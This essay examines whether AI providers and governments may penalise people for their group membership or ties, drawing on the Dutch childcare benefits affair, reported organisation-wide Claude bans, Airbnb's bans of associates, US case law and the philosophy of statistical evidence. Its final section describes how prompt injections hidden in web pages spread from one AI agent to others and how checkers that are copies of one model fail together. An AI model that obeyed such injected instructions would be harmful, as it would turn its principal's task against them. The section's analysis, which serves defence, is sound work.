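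The usual defence of group penalties is that members can often control one another better than an outsider can. In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the law professor Daryl Levinson argued that an authority may sensibly penalise a group even if it doesn't blame the members, because they are well placed to identify and restrain the person responsible, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to do so. Joint-liability lending relies on the same idea.

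A group penalty can work only if members know the rule in advance, can see what the others are doing, and have a lawful way to stop them. A workspace administrator who can read members' conversations and close their accounts meets these conditions. An ordinary employee usually doesn't, and neither does a student who shares a campus network with thousands of strangers. Warning the administrator may therefore achieve most of what suspending the whole workspace would.

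The penalty also has to depend on something the group can control. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts each year, and the provider suspends a whole organisation whenever the monitor flags one of its accounts. If the errors are independent, a firm with 60 innocent users has a 5.8 per cent chance of being wrongly suspended each year (1 − 0.999⁶⁰), and a firm with 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Someone at the smaller firm is almost 60 times as likely to lose access by mistake as someone with a personal account. Colleagues couldn't prevent this by watching one another more closely, because nobody at the firm did anything wrong.

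Sometimes a provider knows that someone in a group is misusing the service but can't tell who. If five people share one login and one of them is using it to write malware, the provider can't stop that person without stopping all five. This can justify penalising the whole group, but only if the provider has good evidence that the culprit is in the group and has seriously tried to identify them. The justification gets weaker as the group grows, and it no longer applies once the provider can separate the culprit from the rest.

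Whether a group penalty is fair also depends on why the provider can't tell the group's members apart. OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that hasn't supplied safety identifiers for its users, as described earlier. The organisation has little cause for complaint, because it could have supplied them. But its users didn't make that choice and probably never heard of it.

A group suspension can also be an emergency measure. If an intruder is attacking a hospital through a company's workspace, the provider may have to suspend the workspace before it knows which account the intruder controls. This is more like evacuating a building than punishing the people in it. The harm must be serious and imminent, and the suspension must be able to stop it. The suspension should last only as long as the provider needs to find the intruder, and each user should regain access once cleared.

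### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government penalised hundreds of parents as a group in a case where none of these defences applied. Parents there who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax service's benefits office pays it in advance and decides later how much the parents were entitled to. Some parents find a childminder through an agency, which passes their payments on to the childminder.

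In 2013 the tax service set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch organisers of large-scale fraud. Its CAF 11 case involved one childminding agency and about 232 families who used it. The National Ombudsman investigated after a lawyer for some of the parents complained, and *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) describes what happened.

In November 2013 inspectors made surprise visits to twenty childminders and found problems in many of their records, such as missing timesheets. They recommended inviting each parent to bring in evidence. In May 2014 inspectors examined the agency's records and had questions about most of the files they checked. Neither inspection established that any particular family had claimed money it wasn't owed, and together they covered only 20 to 30 files. The benefits office then decided to stop payments to all 232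 families.

Dutch law set out the order in which the office should have acted.

| What the law required | What the office did |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the parent for evidence | Asked on 21 July 2014, after deciding to stop the benefit |
| 2. Send a reminder if anything is missing | Skipped this step |
| 3. Suspend payment if there is a concrete sign that something is wrong | Skipped this step |
| 4. End the benefit if the parent turns out not to be entitled to it | Decided this first, on 9 July 2014 |

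The office said it hadn't asked for evidence first because parents might have "created" some. The Ombudsman's investigators replied that people can forge documents at any stage, so this was no reason to skip steps. They concluded that the office had in effect already declared all 232 parents guilty on 9 July.

Many parents handed in everything on the office's list, then heard that it wasn't enough. The office didn't say what was missing. It also blocked new applications starting on 1 September, the day the old benefit ended, and told its staff not to promise parents anything.

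Parents could keep the benefit only if they had paid their childcare bills in full, and without the benefit most of them couldn't. The office held that parents who stopped paying in September had also lost their right to the benefit for January to August, and in nearly every case it demanded that money back. Many families also had to repay benefits for 2012 or 2013. Parents filed 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline on 41 per cent of them, by an average of eighteen months. In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in one parent's case that the office had stopped the benefit improperly and that the parent was entitled to it for the first eight months.

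#### An assumption about four parents in five

In 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Its report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that officials had used the group method in other cases too. They called it the "80% wrong/20% good" approach. According to the report, the ratio was an assumption with no quantitative basis.

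Even if the ratio had been right, about 46 of the 232 families would have done nothing wrong. The other 80 per cent could include parents who had made a clerical error rather than committed fraud, because the office took back a whole year's benefit for faults as small as a missing signature.

Senior officials knew that the method would hurt innocent parents. In 2015 they put an item on their action list to tell politicians about this "dilemma" and its effect on the 20 per cent. The item stayed there for a long time, then disappeared, and the committee found no record that anyone had acted on it.

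The CAF team investigated the agency, consulted the tax service's criminal investigators and the public prosecutor, and found that the agency was not fraudulent. That should have removed the reason for suspecting its customers, but the office kept treating them as potential fraudsters. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, the responsible minister and the head of the tax service realised only in June 2019 that this was wrong.

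#### Could the group penalty have been defended?

The office faced no emergency. It decided in July to stop payments from September, which left more than seven weeks to ask for documents. About €2.4 million a year was at stake, or roughly €10,000 a family, and the government could have recovered any overpayment later. The office could also easily tell the families apart, because each had its own file, bills and bank records. Its own inspectors had suggested looking at the families one by one.

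The parents couldn't police the agency either, because they had no access to its books or to one another's files. They could only leave. A separate project at the social affairs ministry, begun in late 2013, relied on that kind of pressure to push badly run childminding agencies out of business. One of its two methods was to stop the benefits of parents whose paperwork had faults, so that the agencies would lose their income. The proposal called these people "fraudulent parents", while also noting that most agencies and most parents had something wrong with their contracts or timesheets. The minister who approved it later testified that he hadn't realised what he was agreeing to.

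Calling the parents fraudulent made it easier to use them this way. If officials had described the plan as taking money from families to hurt their childcare providers, somebody would probably have objected sooner.

The government audit *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* counted about 1,300 people, including those in CAF 11, whose benefits the office had stopped before investigating them. The office had acted on findings about an agency or other intermediary. The tax service told the auditors that it had ended this practice in July 2016.

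According to *Omzien in verwondering 2*, by the government's advisory committee on the affair (Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen), the parents in CAF 11 suffered less from the sudden stop to their benefits than from what it called institutional bias in how officials then examined their claims. A parent could in principle have got the benefit back by producing receipts, but officials assumed that most of the group were cheating and read the receipts with that in mind, so proof of innocence did little good. The office's guess about the parents led to something that worked like a collective sanction.

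In the wider affair, the office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. The Tweede Kamer committee reports that when the government later checked a sample of these labels, 94 per cent were unjustified by the standards of 2020. The figure shows how little evidence the office needed before it treated someone as a cheat, but it isn't an error rate for the group method, because not all of these people were part of a group investigation.

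The committee concluded that the tax service, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. For years, until October 2019, the Council of State had upheld reclaiming the whole benefit for small faults. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### AI bans that cover whole organisations

When Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo in April 2026, it emailed about a breach of its usage policy but didn't specify which rule had been broken. The only way to appeal was an online form. Tom's Hardware couldn't establish whether Anthropic later restored access on its own initiative or because Belo's complaint had spread on social media.

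If the suspension was a false positive, as it appears to have been, Belo's staff had no culprit to restrain or hand over, and a longer suspension would not have taught them anything. Belo's 15-hour wait was short compared with what the Dutch parents went through, but a company with less public support might have waited longer.

A similar report from the same month is harder to assess because it rests on one person's posts on the forum Hacker News. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the user alpinisme wrote that everyone at an agricultural technology company woke up on a Monday to find their Claude accounts suspended. Alpinisme first gave the number of users as about 70, then corrected it to 110 in a later comment. A day and a half after the suspension, the company had heard nothing from Anthropic.

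Nobody has confirmed why the organisation was banned. In the post, the writer objects to banning an organisation for one individual's behaviour, but was only guessing that this was the cause. The writer also wondered whether conversations about fertiliser, which can be used to make explosives, had set off an alarm. The ban may have been a false positive like Belo's.

Whatever caused the suspension, the email seemed to be about the recipient alone and invited a personal appeal, so the writer first went back over their own recent activity for anything that might have broken the rules. A group suspension that reads like an individual accusation makes every innocent member wonder what they did. It also prevents the group from policing itself, because the members don't know that there is a group problem to solve.

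The company's separate account for connecting its own software to Claude kept working. Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it, which the administrators couldn't view because their email addresses were banned. If the suspension was meant to stop someone dangerous at the company, it left that person another way to reach the model and locked out the people best placed to check how that person was using it.

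As alpinisme pointed out, a rule that bans everyone for one person's conduct also gives each member power over the rest. The threat of a group penalty is supposed to make people restrain a troublemaker, but an employee with a grudge could use the rule to cut off the whole company by typing a few forbidden requests.

### Airbnb and the companions of banned guests

Companies sometimes ban a person's associates one at a time. In 2023 the technology site Motherboard reported that the short-term rental company Airbnb was banning some people because they were closely associated with users it had already banned. Airbnb confirmed this and said it did so when it thought the person was likely to travel with the banned user.

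The reasoning is sound in some cases. If Airbnb bans a man for wrecking a house, the ban achieves nothing when his girlfriend books another and brings him along. Airbnb can have reason to refuse her booking without thinking that she would damage anything herself.

But the ban also covers the trips she takes without him. Airbnb could have refused bookings on which he was a guest, or asked her to confirm who would be staying and held her to the answer. Those measures would be harder to enforce, since she could lie, but they would leave her free to visit her mother. The ban penalises her for trips with him that may never happen, and she can end it only by persuading Airbnb that she won't travel with him or that the original ban was wrong.

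A tie to a banned user is usually a weaker reason for a ban on an AI service than on a home-rental service. A banned guest can stay in a house that a companion books, but a banned AI user gains nothing from a friend's account unless the friend lends it or passes on the answers. The AI provider can look for signs of either in the friend's account and, if it finds them, act on what the friend did.

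### Exclusion by category

Providers also turn away whole categories of people without accusing any of them of misconduct. These exclusions resemble collective sanctions because they ignore individual innocence, but they are not a response to any member's conduct.

Anthropic doesn't offer its services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended this restriction to businesses elsewhere that companies from those countries control, because some of these companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. RTÉ reported that the rule applies to any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions.

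Anthropic's reason is that such businesses may face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. This argument is about common control, so it would hold even if everyone at the subsidiary were honest, because an honest manager can still receive an order. But ownership is only a rough measure of that risk. The rule denies access to a kitchen design company that is 51 per cent Chinese-owned, but not to a surveillance software company that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned. The advantage of an ownership test is that a company can check whether it qualifies before signing up, and can use its share register to challenge a mistake.

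A person's nationality is a much weaker guide to who controls them. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (October 2026) described complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to verify their identity. One lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and others in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's policy lists supported regions and doesn't mention citizenship.

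The cause is unconfirmed, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. Some people with Chinese passports had passed the same check, so there may be no rule about nationality. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him that its systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. If that was true, he was banned for his conduct. But if he was really banned because his passport put him in an excluded category, the letter wrongly accused him of misconduct, and he couldn't answer the accusation by explaining what he used Claude for.

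#### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It may have been this broad because American export rules have long treated giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

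According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the method it had reviewed amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Officials had defined the group by nationality, and the company evidently couldn't sort its customers by nationality by that evening. When a provider can't apply a group exclusion precisely, it tends to exclude people outside the group too. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later.

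Nobody claimed that foreign users in general had misused the models. If the method was dangerous, an American could have used it just as well, so restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suggested the administration instead meant to punish Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. If they were right, the order was closer to a collective sanction than it looked, because customers lost a service over a quarrel between its maker and the government.

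### The American rule that guilt is personal

American courts have limited how far a government may hold people responsible for their associates. The best-known statement of this principle comes from *Scales v. United States* (1961). Junius Scales, a Communist Party official, was convicted under a law against belonging to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The Supreme Court wrote that in American law "guilt is personal", and read the law as covering only active members who knew of the party's illegal aims and specifically intended to further them. It found that Scales met that test, and he went to prison.

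*Healy v. James* (1972) concerned a public college in Connecticut that had refused to recognise a student group because of its links to Students for a Democratic Society, a national movement whose chapters had disrupted other campuses. The Supreme Court held that the link alone did not justify the refusal. The college could, however, require the group to promise to obey reasonable campus rules, and could refuse recognition if it wouldn't. This condition held the students responsible for their own future conduct rather than for what other chapters had done.

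*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) arose from a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi. Some supporters of the boycott used violence, and a state court ordered a large group of participants to pay for all the shops' losses over several years, more than a million dollars. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that people who had used violence could owe damages for the harm it caused, but others could not be liable just for belonging to the same group. To recover damages from the others, the shops would have had to show that the group itself had unlawful goals and that each person meant to further them.

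While these cases are about penalties, *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) applies a similar idea to investigation, which is closer to what happens when a monitor sends a conversation to a reviewer. Police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also searched the customers, and found heroin on Ventura Ybarra. The Court held that being near people under suspicion did not by itself give the police probable cause to search him. Finding the drugs could not justify the search afterwards.

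How much a person's company counts depends on the circumstances. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men, none of whom would say whose it was. The US Supreme Court held that police could arrest all three, because people sharing a small car are more likely to be acting together than customers in a bar.

#### Conspiracy and support for terrorists

Conspiracy law seems to contradict all this. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), someone who joins a conspiracy can be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further it. Daniel Pinkerton was convicted of his brother's tax offences, although he was in prison when his brother committed some of them.

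The usual answer is that a conspirator's guilt is still personal because it begins with their own act of agreeing, which friends and colleagues have not done. This answers only part of the objection, since under *Pinkerton* courts can punish conspirators for crimes they may not have known about. But it rightly requires prosecutors to prove the agreement first, and friendship alone doesn't prove it.

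*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went further in the government's favour. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to organisations the government has designated as terrorist. A group of activists wanted to teach one such organisation, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held by six votes to three that the government could forbid this. The activists could be convicted without intending any violence, as long as they knew what kind of organisation they were helping.

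The majority said the law punished support, not association, so people could still join such an organisation or speak independently in favour of its cause. The three dissenters would have required proof that someone teaching peaceful methods knew or intended that the teaching would help terrorism. The two sides disagreed about what a person must know or intend to be guilty, but both considered what the person had done, which a ban based on friendship alone ignores. A rule modelled on this case would apply to the requester in the scanner example if she had knowingly given the banned friend her password, but not if she had only appeared in his address book.

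#### Why the rule doesn't bind AI providers

The constitutional rights behind these decisions restrict governments. Connecticut's public college had to justify its refusal to the Supreme Court, but a private college could have refused the same students without raising a constitutional question. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court confirmed that the First Amendment doesn't bind a private company just because it provides a place for other people to speak. By the same reasoning, the First Amendment doesn't restrict a private AI company that suspends a customer.

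That changes if the government is behind the decision. The Court held again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten a company to make it punish speech that the officials themselves couldn't punish. The order of June 2026 was an act of government, so foreigners living in the United States could at least have tried to challenge it on constitutional grounds. The rule that guilt is personal might not have helped them much, because the order contained no accusation against them.

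There are good reasons not to hold companies to the same standard as a criminal court. Losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than going to prison, and customers can often go elsewhere. A company must also be able to act on evidence too weak to convict anyone. These reasons weaken as people come to depend on a few providers for their work, and if those providers share their suspicions with one another. The Dutch parents depended on the state for about €10,000 a year, and much of the harm came from how quickly the state could take that money away.

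For now, the employee who loses access along with 199 colleagues has to rely on the discrimination, privacy and consumer laws that apply to private companies, or on the contract with the provider. Her employer signed that contract, so she may not be able to enforce it herself.

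## The claim to be judged as an individual

Even if the suspended employee has no legal claim, she can say that the provider has wronged her. So can the requester who can't get a network scanner because of what her friend did. Their complaint rests on an argument like this:

1. A provider may treat people worse only for their own conduct, or on evidence about them.
2. A tie to someone else is neither conduct nor evidence about the person who has it.
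3. A monitor therefore wrongs the people it restricts because of their ties.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The claim about ties looks like the weaker of the two. In the earlier worked example, a tie to a banned account raised the probability of misuse from 0.1 to 3.8 per cent, and anything that raises a probability is evidence in the ordinary sense. The requester can reply that the tie is evidence about people with banned friends rather than about her. Philosophers of law have argued over that distinction since the 1970s, mostly through a hypothetical case about gatecrashers at a rodeo.

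### A crowd that mostly didn't pay

In L. Jonathan Cohen's example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not, and the probability that A didn't pay is 0.501. Yet it seems unjust for A to lose. The organisers could win against every spectator in the same way, including the 499 who paid.

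A higher probability doesn't remove the difficulty. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a crowd in which only ten people in a thousand bought tickets, and convicting a random spectator of gatecrashing still seems wrong. It also compares two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies a Blue Bus. In the other, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony but typically not the market-share evidence, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

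Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that the rodeo case misdescribes how courts work. A court starts with a particular wrongful act and asks whether the defendant did it. There were 501 fraudulent entries, and the chance that A made any given one is only 1 in 1,000. This objection doesn't seem to resolve the case, since A entered only once and the organisers could sue over that entry. Schauer also accepts that the bus case raises a separate problem that his objection doesn't solve.

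His point applies more strongly to a monitor. A shared payment card raises suspicion of a specific act, opening a new account after a ban, but the friendship does not. The monitor starts with the requester and assesses whether she is the sort of person who might do something wrong.

Schauer suspects that the law is sometimes too strict about this. Suppose four women separately accuse John of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80 per cent likely to be true. No single accusation would meet the criminal standard of proof, but if they are independent, the chance that he is guilty of at least one assault is 99.84 per cent. (Schauer prints 99.984, apparently a slip.) Perhaps a court should be able to convict him. But John's case differs from that of a requester with four banned friends, because all four accusations are about John and nobody has accused the requester of anything.

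### What the statistics lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That figure has no causal connection to whether Red Cab caused the accident. A witness's statement that the taxi looked red could have such a connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to him.

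The evidence can also be something that helped cause the accident. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident. Or the evidence and the accident may share a cause. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks away soon after the first accident, his drunkenness would explain both.

Thomson doesn't think such evidence is always stronger, since a witness may be less reliable than a good statistic. But even if a red cab was to blame, a court that finds against Red Cab on the 60 per cent figure alone is right only by luck, and she thinks it unjust to impose liability that way.

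Enoch and colleagues offer a different test. A belief is *sensitive* if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who learned that her lottery ticket lost by checking the numbers in a newspaper probably wouldn't have believed it if the ticket had won, but someone who inferred it from the million-to-one odds would have. Likewise, a court that relied on the size of the unpaid crowd would have found against A even if he had paid.

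Enoch and colleagues don't conclude that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose you had to choose a legal system for your children, either one that convicted people only when it knew they were guilty or one that convicted fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they regard preferring the first as a fetish about knowledge, a charge they repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* They distrust statistics for a practical reason. If 98 per cent of a crowd are gatecrashers and the court will convict anyone in it, a person at the gate gains nothing by buying a ticket.

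Moss, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that a belief about a probability can be knowledge, or fall short of it. The organisers may be justified in being 50 per cent confident that A didn't pay, but they don't know that he is 50 per cent likely not to have paid, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the pattern in the crowd. Her explanation relies on the "rule of consideration", a moral norm under which we should keep in mind that a particular person may be an exception. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that her account of legal proof depends entirely on this norm, and rejects the account.

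### A payment card and a friendship

Suppose the provider finds the banned user's card on the new account and wants to know whether he opened it. His opening it would explain why the card is there, so there is a causal connection. But if four relatives use the card, it is individual evidence that one of the four opened the account, not that the banned user did. Similarly, in Thomson's example, what Mrs Smith saw is individual evidence that a taxi caused her accident, but not that a red one did, because a taxi's colour has nothing to do with whether it looks like a taxi.

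The other two theories lead to much the same conclusion. If his sister had opened the account, the family card would still have matched and the provider would still have blamed him, so its belief isn't sensitive. The provider also hasn't ruled out the sister, which Moss would require.

In the friendship case, the provider wants to know whether the requester means to misuse the scanner. The friendship would exist even if she didn't, so a suspicion based on it isn't sensitive. The provider can also hardly rule out that she is harmless, since nearly everyone with the tie was harmless in the earlier example.

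Thomson's test is harder to apply because it depends on why the friends of misusers are riskier, which a provider can rarely tell. If the banned friend drew the requester into his plot, the friendship helps to explain her misuse, much as the party would explain the accident. If they became friends because both hated the hospital, that hatred caused both the friendship and the misuse. If they became friends only because both like computers, the friendship has no connection with misuse.

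The theories disagree most clearly when the provider knows a little more. Suppose the banned account contains a message inviting the requester to help with the plot. Thomson would presumably count this message as individual evidence, because the invitation would help explain her joining in. But the message fails the sensitivity test, because it would be there even if she had refused.

| What the provider has found | Causal connection (Thomson) | Sensitive (Enoch and colleagues) | Exceptions ruled out (Moss) |
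|---|---|---|---|
| A card that only the banned user can use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A card that four relatives share | Only to the family | No | No |
| A friendship | Unknown | No | No |
| A friend's invitation to join the plot | Yes | No | No |

Thomson's answer about the invitation seems better. Courts hear evidence of motive all the time, and Enoch and colleagues admit that their argument about incentives seems to count against such evidence too. An invitation is a good reason to look at what the requester did next, though it doesn't show that she accepted.

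Thomson and Moss also differ over the risk score. Thomson's strict requirement applies to declaring someone guilty, and she accepts that people may call something probable on weaker grounds. On her view, a monitor could therefore report that the requester has a 4 per cent risk of misuse. On Moss's view, the provider might not know that the risk is 4 per cent. But Moss is discussing legal proof here, and a provider doesn't need proof to look at a request again.

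The argument about incentives is weaker here than at the rodeo, because the provider also sees what the requester asks for. She still has a reason to behave well unless the friendship alone would get her banned.

The choice between legal systems is more awkward for her. Using ties may reduce mistakes overall, as it did in the Bitcoin test. Parents who didn't know whom their children would befriend might well prefer the monitor that uses ties. A parent whose daughter already had a banned friend might not, because some of the remaining mistakes would fall on people like her. Although lower error rates answer the complaint that the monitor is careless, the daughter could still object that she bears more than her share of its errors.

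Refusing to act on statistics can also be unfair. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone, because otherwise they may do a serious injustice to the person who was harmed. In a 1980 California case, women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The state's supreme court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those companies had all sold the drug, and the women had no way to get better evidence. The requester has done nothing comparable, and the provider can usually find out more by looking at her account.

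### Does all evidence generalise?

In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer made a broader objection. He argued that all evidence depends on generalisations, which threatens the whole distinction between individual and statistical evidence. A court believes a witness who saw A climb the fence because people with decent eyesight are usually right about what they see in daylight. If the witness's evidence is therefore also statistical, a tie to a banned user can't be unfair evidence merely because it is statistical.

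Thomson had already considered this kind of objection, and she can accept most of it. Our confidence that the taxi's colour caused the witness's report may well rest on statistics about witnesses. She asks only that the statistics support a causal connection with the particular case. Figures about a group can sometimes support such a connection. If the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, the company may be discriminating on purpose, which would explain both the figures and its refusal to hire a particular applicant.

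So the requester can't just point out that a tie is statistical evidence. She needs to explain what treating her as an individual requires. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that it doesn't require others to stop generalising. He develops the idea in a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, arguing that people are individuals in the morally relevant sense because they shape their own lives through their choices. Anyone who judges them must therefore give reasonable weight to the available evidence of those choices. An employer fails to do this if he rejects a man for his criminal record despite obvious signs that the man has reformed.

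On Eidelson's view, a monitor may count the friendship against the requester, but it must also consider her four years of authorised security testing and allow that she may choose differently from her friend. She therefore has a strong complaint if the provider has her record and doesn't consult it, but a much weaker one if her account is an hour old and the friendship is all the provider knows.

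Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition helps her even less. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, reports his view that we treat someone as an individual if our treatment is "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to us. On this definition, a provider that ignored an informative friendship would fail to treat the requester as an individual.

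The definition also raises the question of whether people have a separate right to be treated as individuals. If the right is only to have others use the evidence well, a monitor that misread the requester's own messages would violate it just as much. Eidelson takes this as an objection to the definition, but one could instead conclude that people can claim only careful judgement. The requester might not want even that from an AI provider, since using all the relevant information could mean reading everything she has ever written to the model.

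Munch and Knudsen add that ignoring someone's membership of a group can also be a mistake. Some groups act together and have something like intentions of their own, while others are only categories. A worker who writes messages for a scam company acts partly as a member of it, and a reviewer who reads the messages as one person's work will misunderstand them. But customers of the same reseller don't act together, and friends don't necessarily either.

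### Answering for one's company

If choices matter so much, perhaps the requester should be judged for choosing her friend. Some choices of company reveal a good deal about a person. If someone joins a chat group that openly plans attacks on hospitals, and stays after reading the plans, a provider can reasonably hold that against them.

What a person's choice of friend shows about her depends on what she knew. If the requester met her friend at school, years before his plot, her choice shows nothing about her attitude to it. Even staying friends after the ban is ambiguous. She may be trying to talk him out of it, or may believe him when he says the ban was a mistake. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) mentions in a note that some philosophers think we should sometimes defer to our friends against the evidence. A person who does so may be wrong about the friend without sharing his aims.

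If the banned user is the requester's brother, the tie isn't her conduct, because she didn't choose it. She may, however, choose to live with him or lend him her laptop. If a stranger uploads her phone number, or she buys access from a reseller that also serves criminals, she may not know that a tie exists, in which case she can't be held responsible for it.

How much choice a person had in a relationship is a poor guide to what that relationship predicts. A woman's brother who lives in her flat can borrow her account more easily than a friend in another country can, so her relationship with her brother may be the better reason to check who is typing, though it would give the provider no reason to blame her.

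### Avoiding lawful company

If a provider counts people's lawful associations against them, some may avoid those associations. American courts have long taken this danger seriously when governments cause it. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the civil rights organisation to reveal its members' names. Members had lost jobs and faced threats after earlier disclosures, so the Court had good reason to predict that another would probably drive people away.

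More direct evidence comes from New York, where the police spent years after 2001 watching mosques, cafés and Muslim student groups. For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), civil rights groups interviewed dozens of people in the affected communities. Some described staying away from mosques or student meetings, and others had become wary of newcomers who might be informants. The interviews show that this avoidance happened, but not how common it was, because opponents of the surveillance chose whom to interview.

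Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. He measured what people did, which is more reliable than what they remember, but his finding about reading articles may not apply to seeing friends.

There is less evidence about companies. The prediction that borrowers would drop friends to protect their credit scores comes from a mathematical model, and no published study appears to have tested whether AI users avoid one another. The effect on AI users is probably smaller than the effect in New York, because an AI provider can't arrest anyone. It would fall mainly on people with good reasons to know offenders, such as defence lawyers and those who help young hackers find lawful work. If these people kept their distance, offenders would lose contact with some of those most likely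 to change their minds.

### What is left of the argument

A provider may ban someone, or otherwise treat them as a wrongdoer, only on the basis of their own conduct or evidence about them. Other restrictions don't always have to meet this standard. For example, a provider may briefly suspend a whole workspace to stop an intruder, as long as it doesn't pretend that everyone there is a suspect.

The claim that a tie is neither conduct nor evidence is too broad. A card that only the banned user can use is evidence about who opened the account, and joining a group to help with its attacks is conduct. The claim is nearly right about a friendship when the provider knows nothing else about it. Such a friendship isn't misconduct, and although it may shift the odds a little, it doesn't connect the requester with any particular wrong.

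A monitor therefore wrongs some, but not all, of the people it restricts because of a tie. It wrongs the requester if it treats her as a wrongdoer because of the friendship alone, or if it has the record of her own work and never looks at it. If a reviewer only takes a second look at her request, she can't complain of being condemned for what her friend did, but she can still ask whether the friendship was a good enough reason to read her conversation.

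## When the requester is an AI agent

Sometimes the request for a network scanner comes from an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes asking other agents for help. For example, a company's network manager asks an agent to list every machine in the office, and the agent works out that it needs a scanner and asks a model to write one. Because the agent has no friends or relatives, the monitor can't use such ties to judge it.

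The agent still has ties, starting with its *principal*, the person or organisation that gave it the task (here, the network manager). A developer built it, and it runs on a model that many other agents use. Other agents may have called it, and it has read web pages, emails and messages. If it asks for something harmful, any of these could be the reason.

### Copies of one model

Two agents that run on the same model are more alike than friends usually are, because they share the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A hidden instruction in a web page that fools one agent will probably fool the other. A provider that finds an agent hijacked this way therefore has good reason to check other agents on the same model that have read the same page, even if the agents have never exchanged a message.

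Shared weights suggest that two agents have the same weaknesses, but not that their principals want the same thing. Millions of honest people may use the model that a banned agent ran on, so the model is about as informative about a principal's intentions as an internet address shared by many users.

Copies can also make a bad decision look well supported. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warns that agreement between agents can overstate the evidence when they share a model or a source. Suppose three agents check each request, and each agent wrongly approves one harmful request in ten. All three will approve only one harmful request in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they are copies that fail on the same requests.

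### How a malicious instruction spreads

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent was only supposed to read. An agent that obeys may repeat the instruction in its own messages, and agents that receive those messages may obey it too.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agents an attacker controls from the agents they infect, which behaved properly at first. In one experiment, when a defence dealt only with the attacker's agents, the infected agents kept spreading the harm. After three rounds of messages, attacks through agents' tools succeeded 30 per cent more often than when the defence dealt with both groups.

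Zhou and colleagues also state a "guilt-by-association principle". If infection travels only through messages, every infected agent must have a neighbour that is infected or controlled by an attacker, so an agent whose neighbours are all healthy must be healthy too. The rule doesn't hold for people, who can decide to misuse a service without help. It doesn't hold perfectly for agents either, since an agent can read a poisoned web page or make a mistake.

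Judging an agent by its network works much better for ruling out compromise than for establishing it. An agent connected to a compromised one is more likely to be compromised itself, but many such agents resist the malicious instruction or never receive it.

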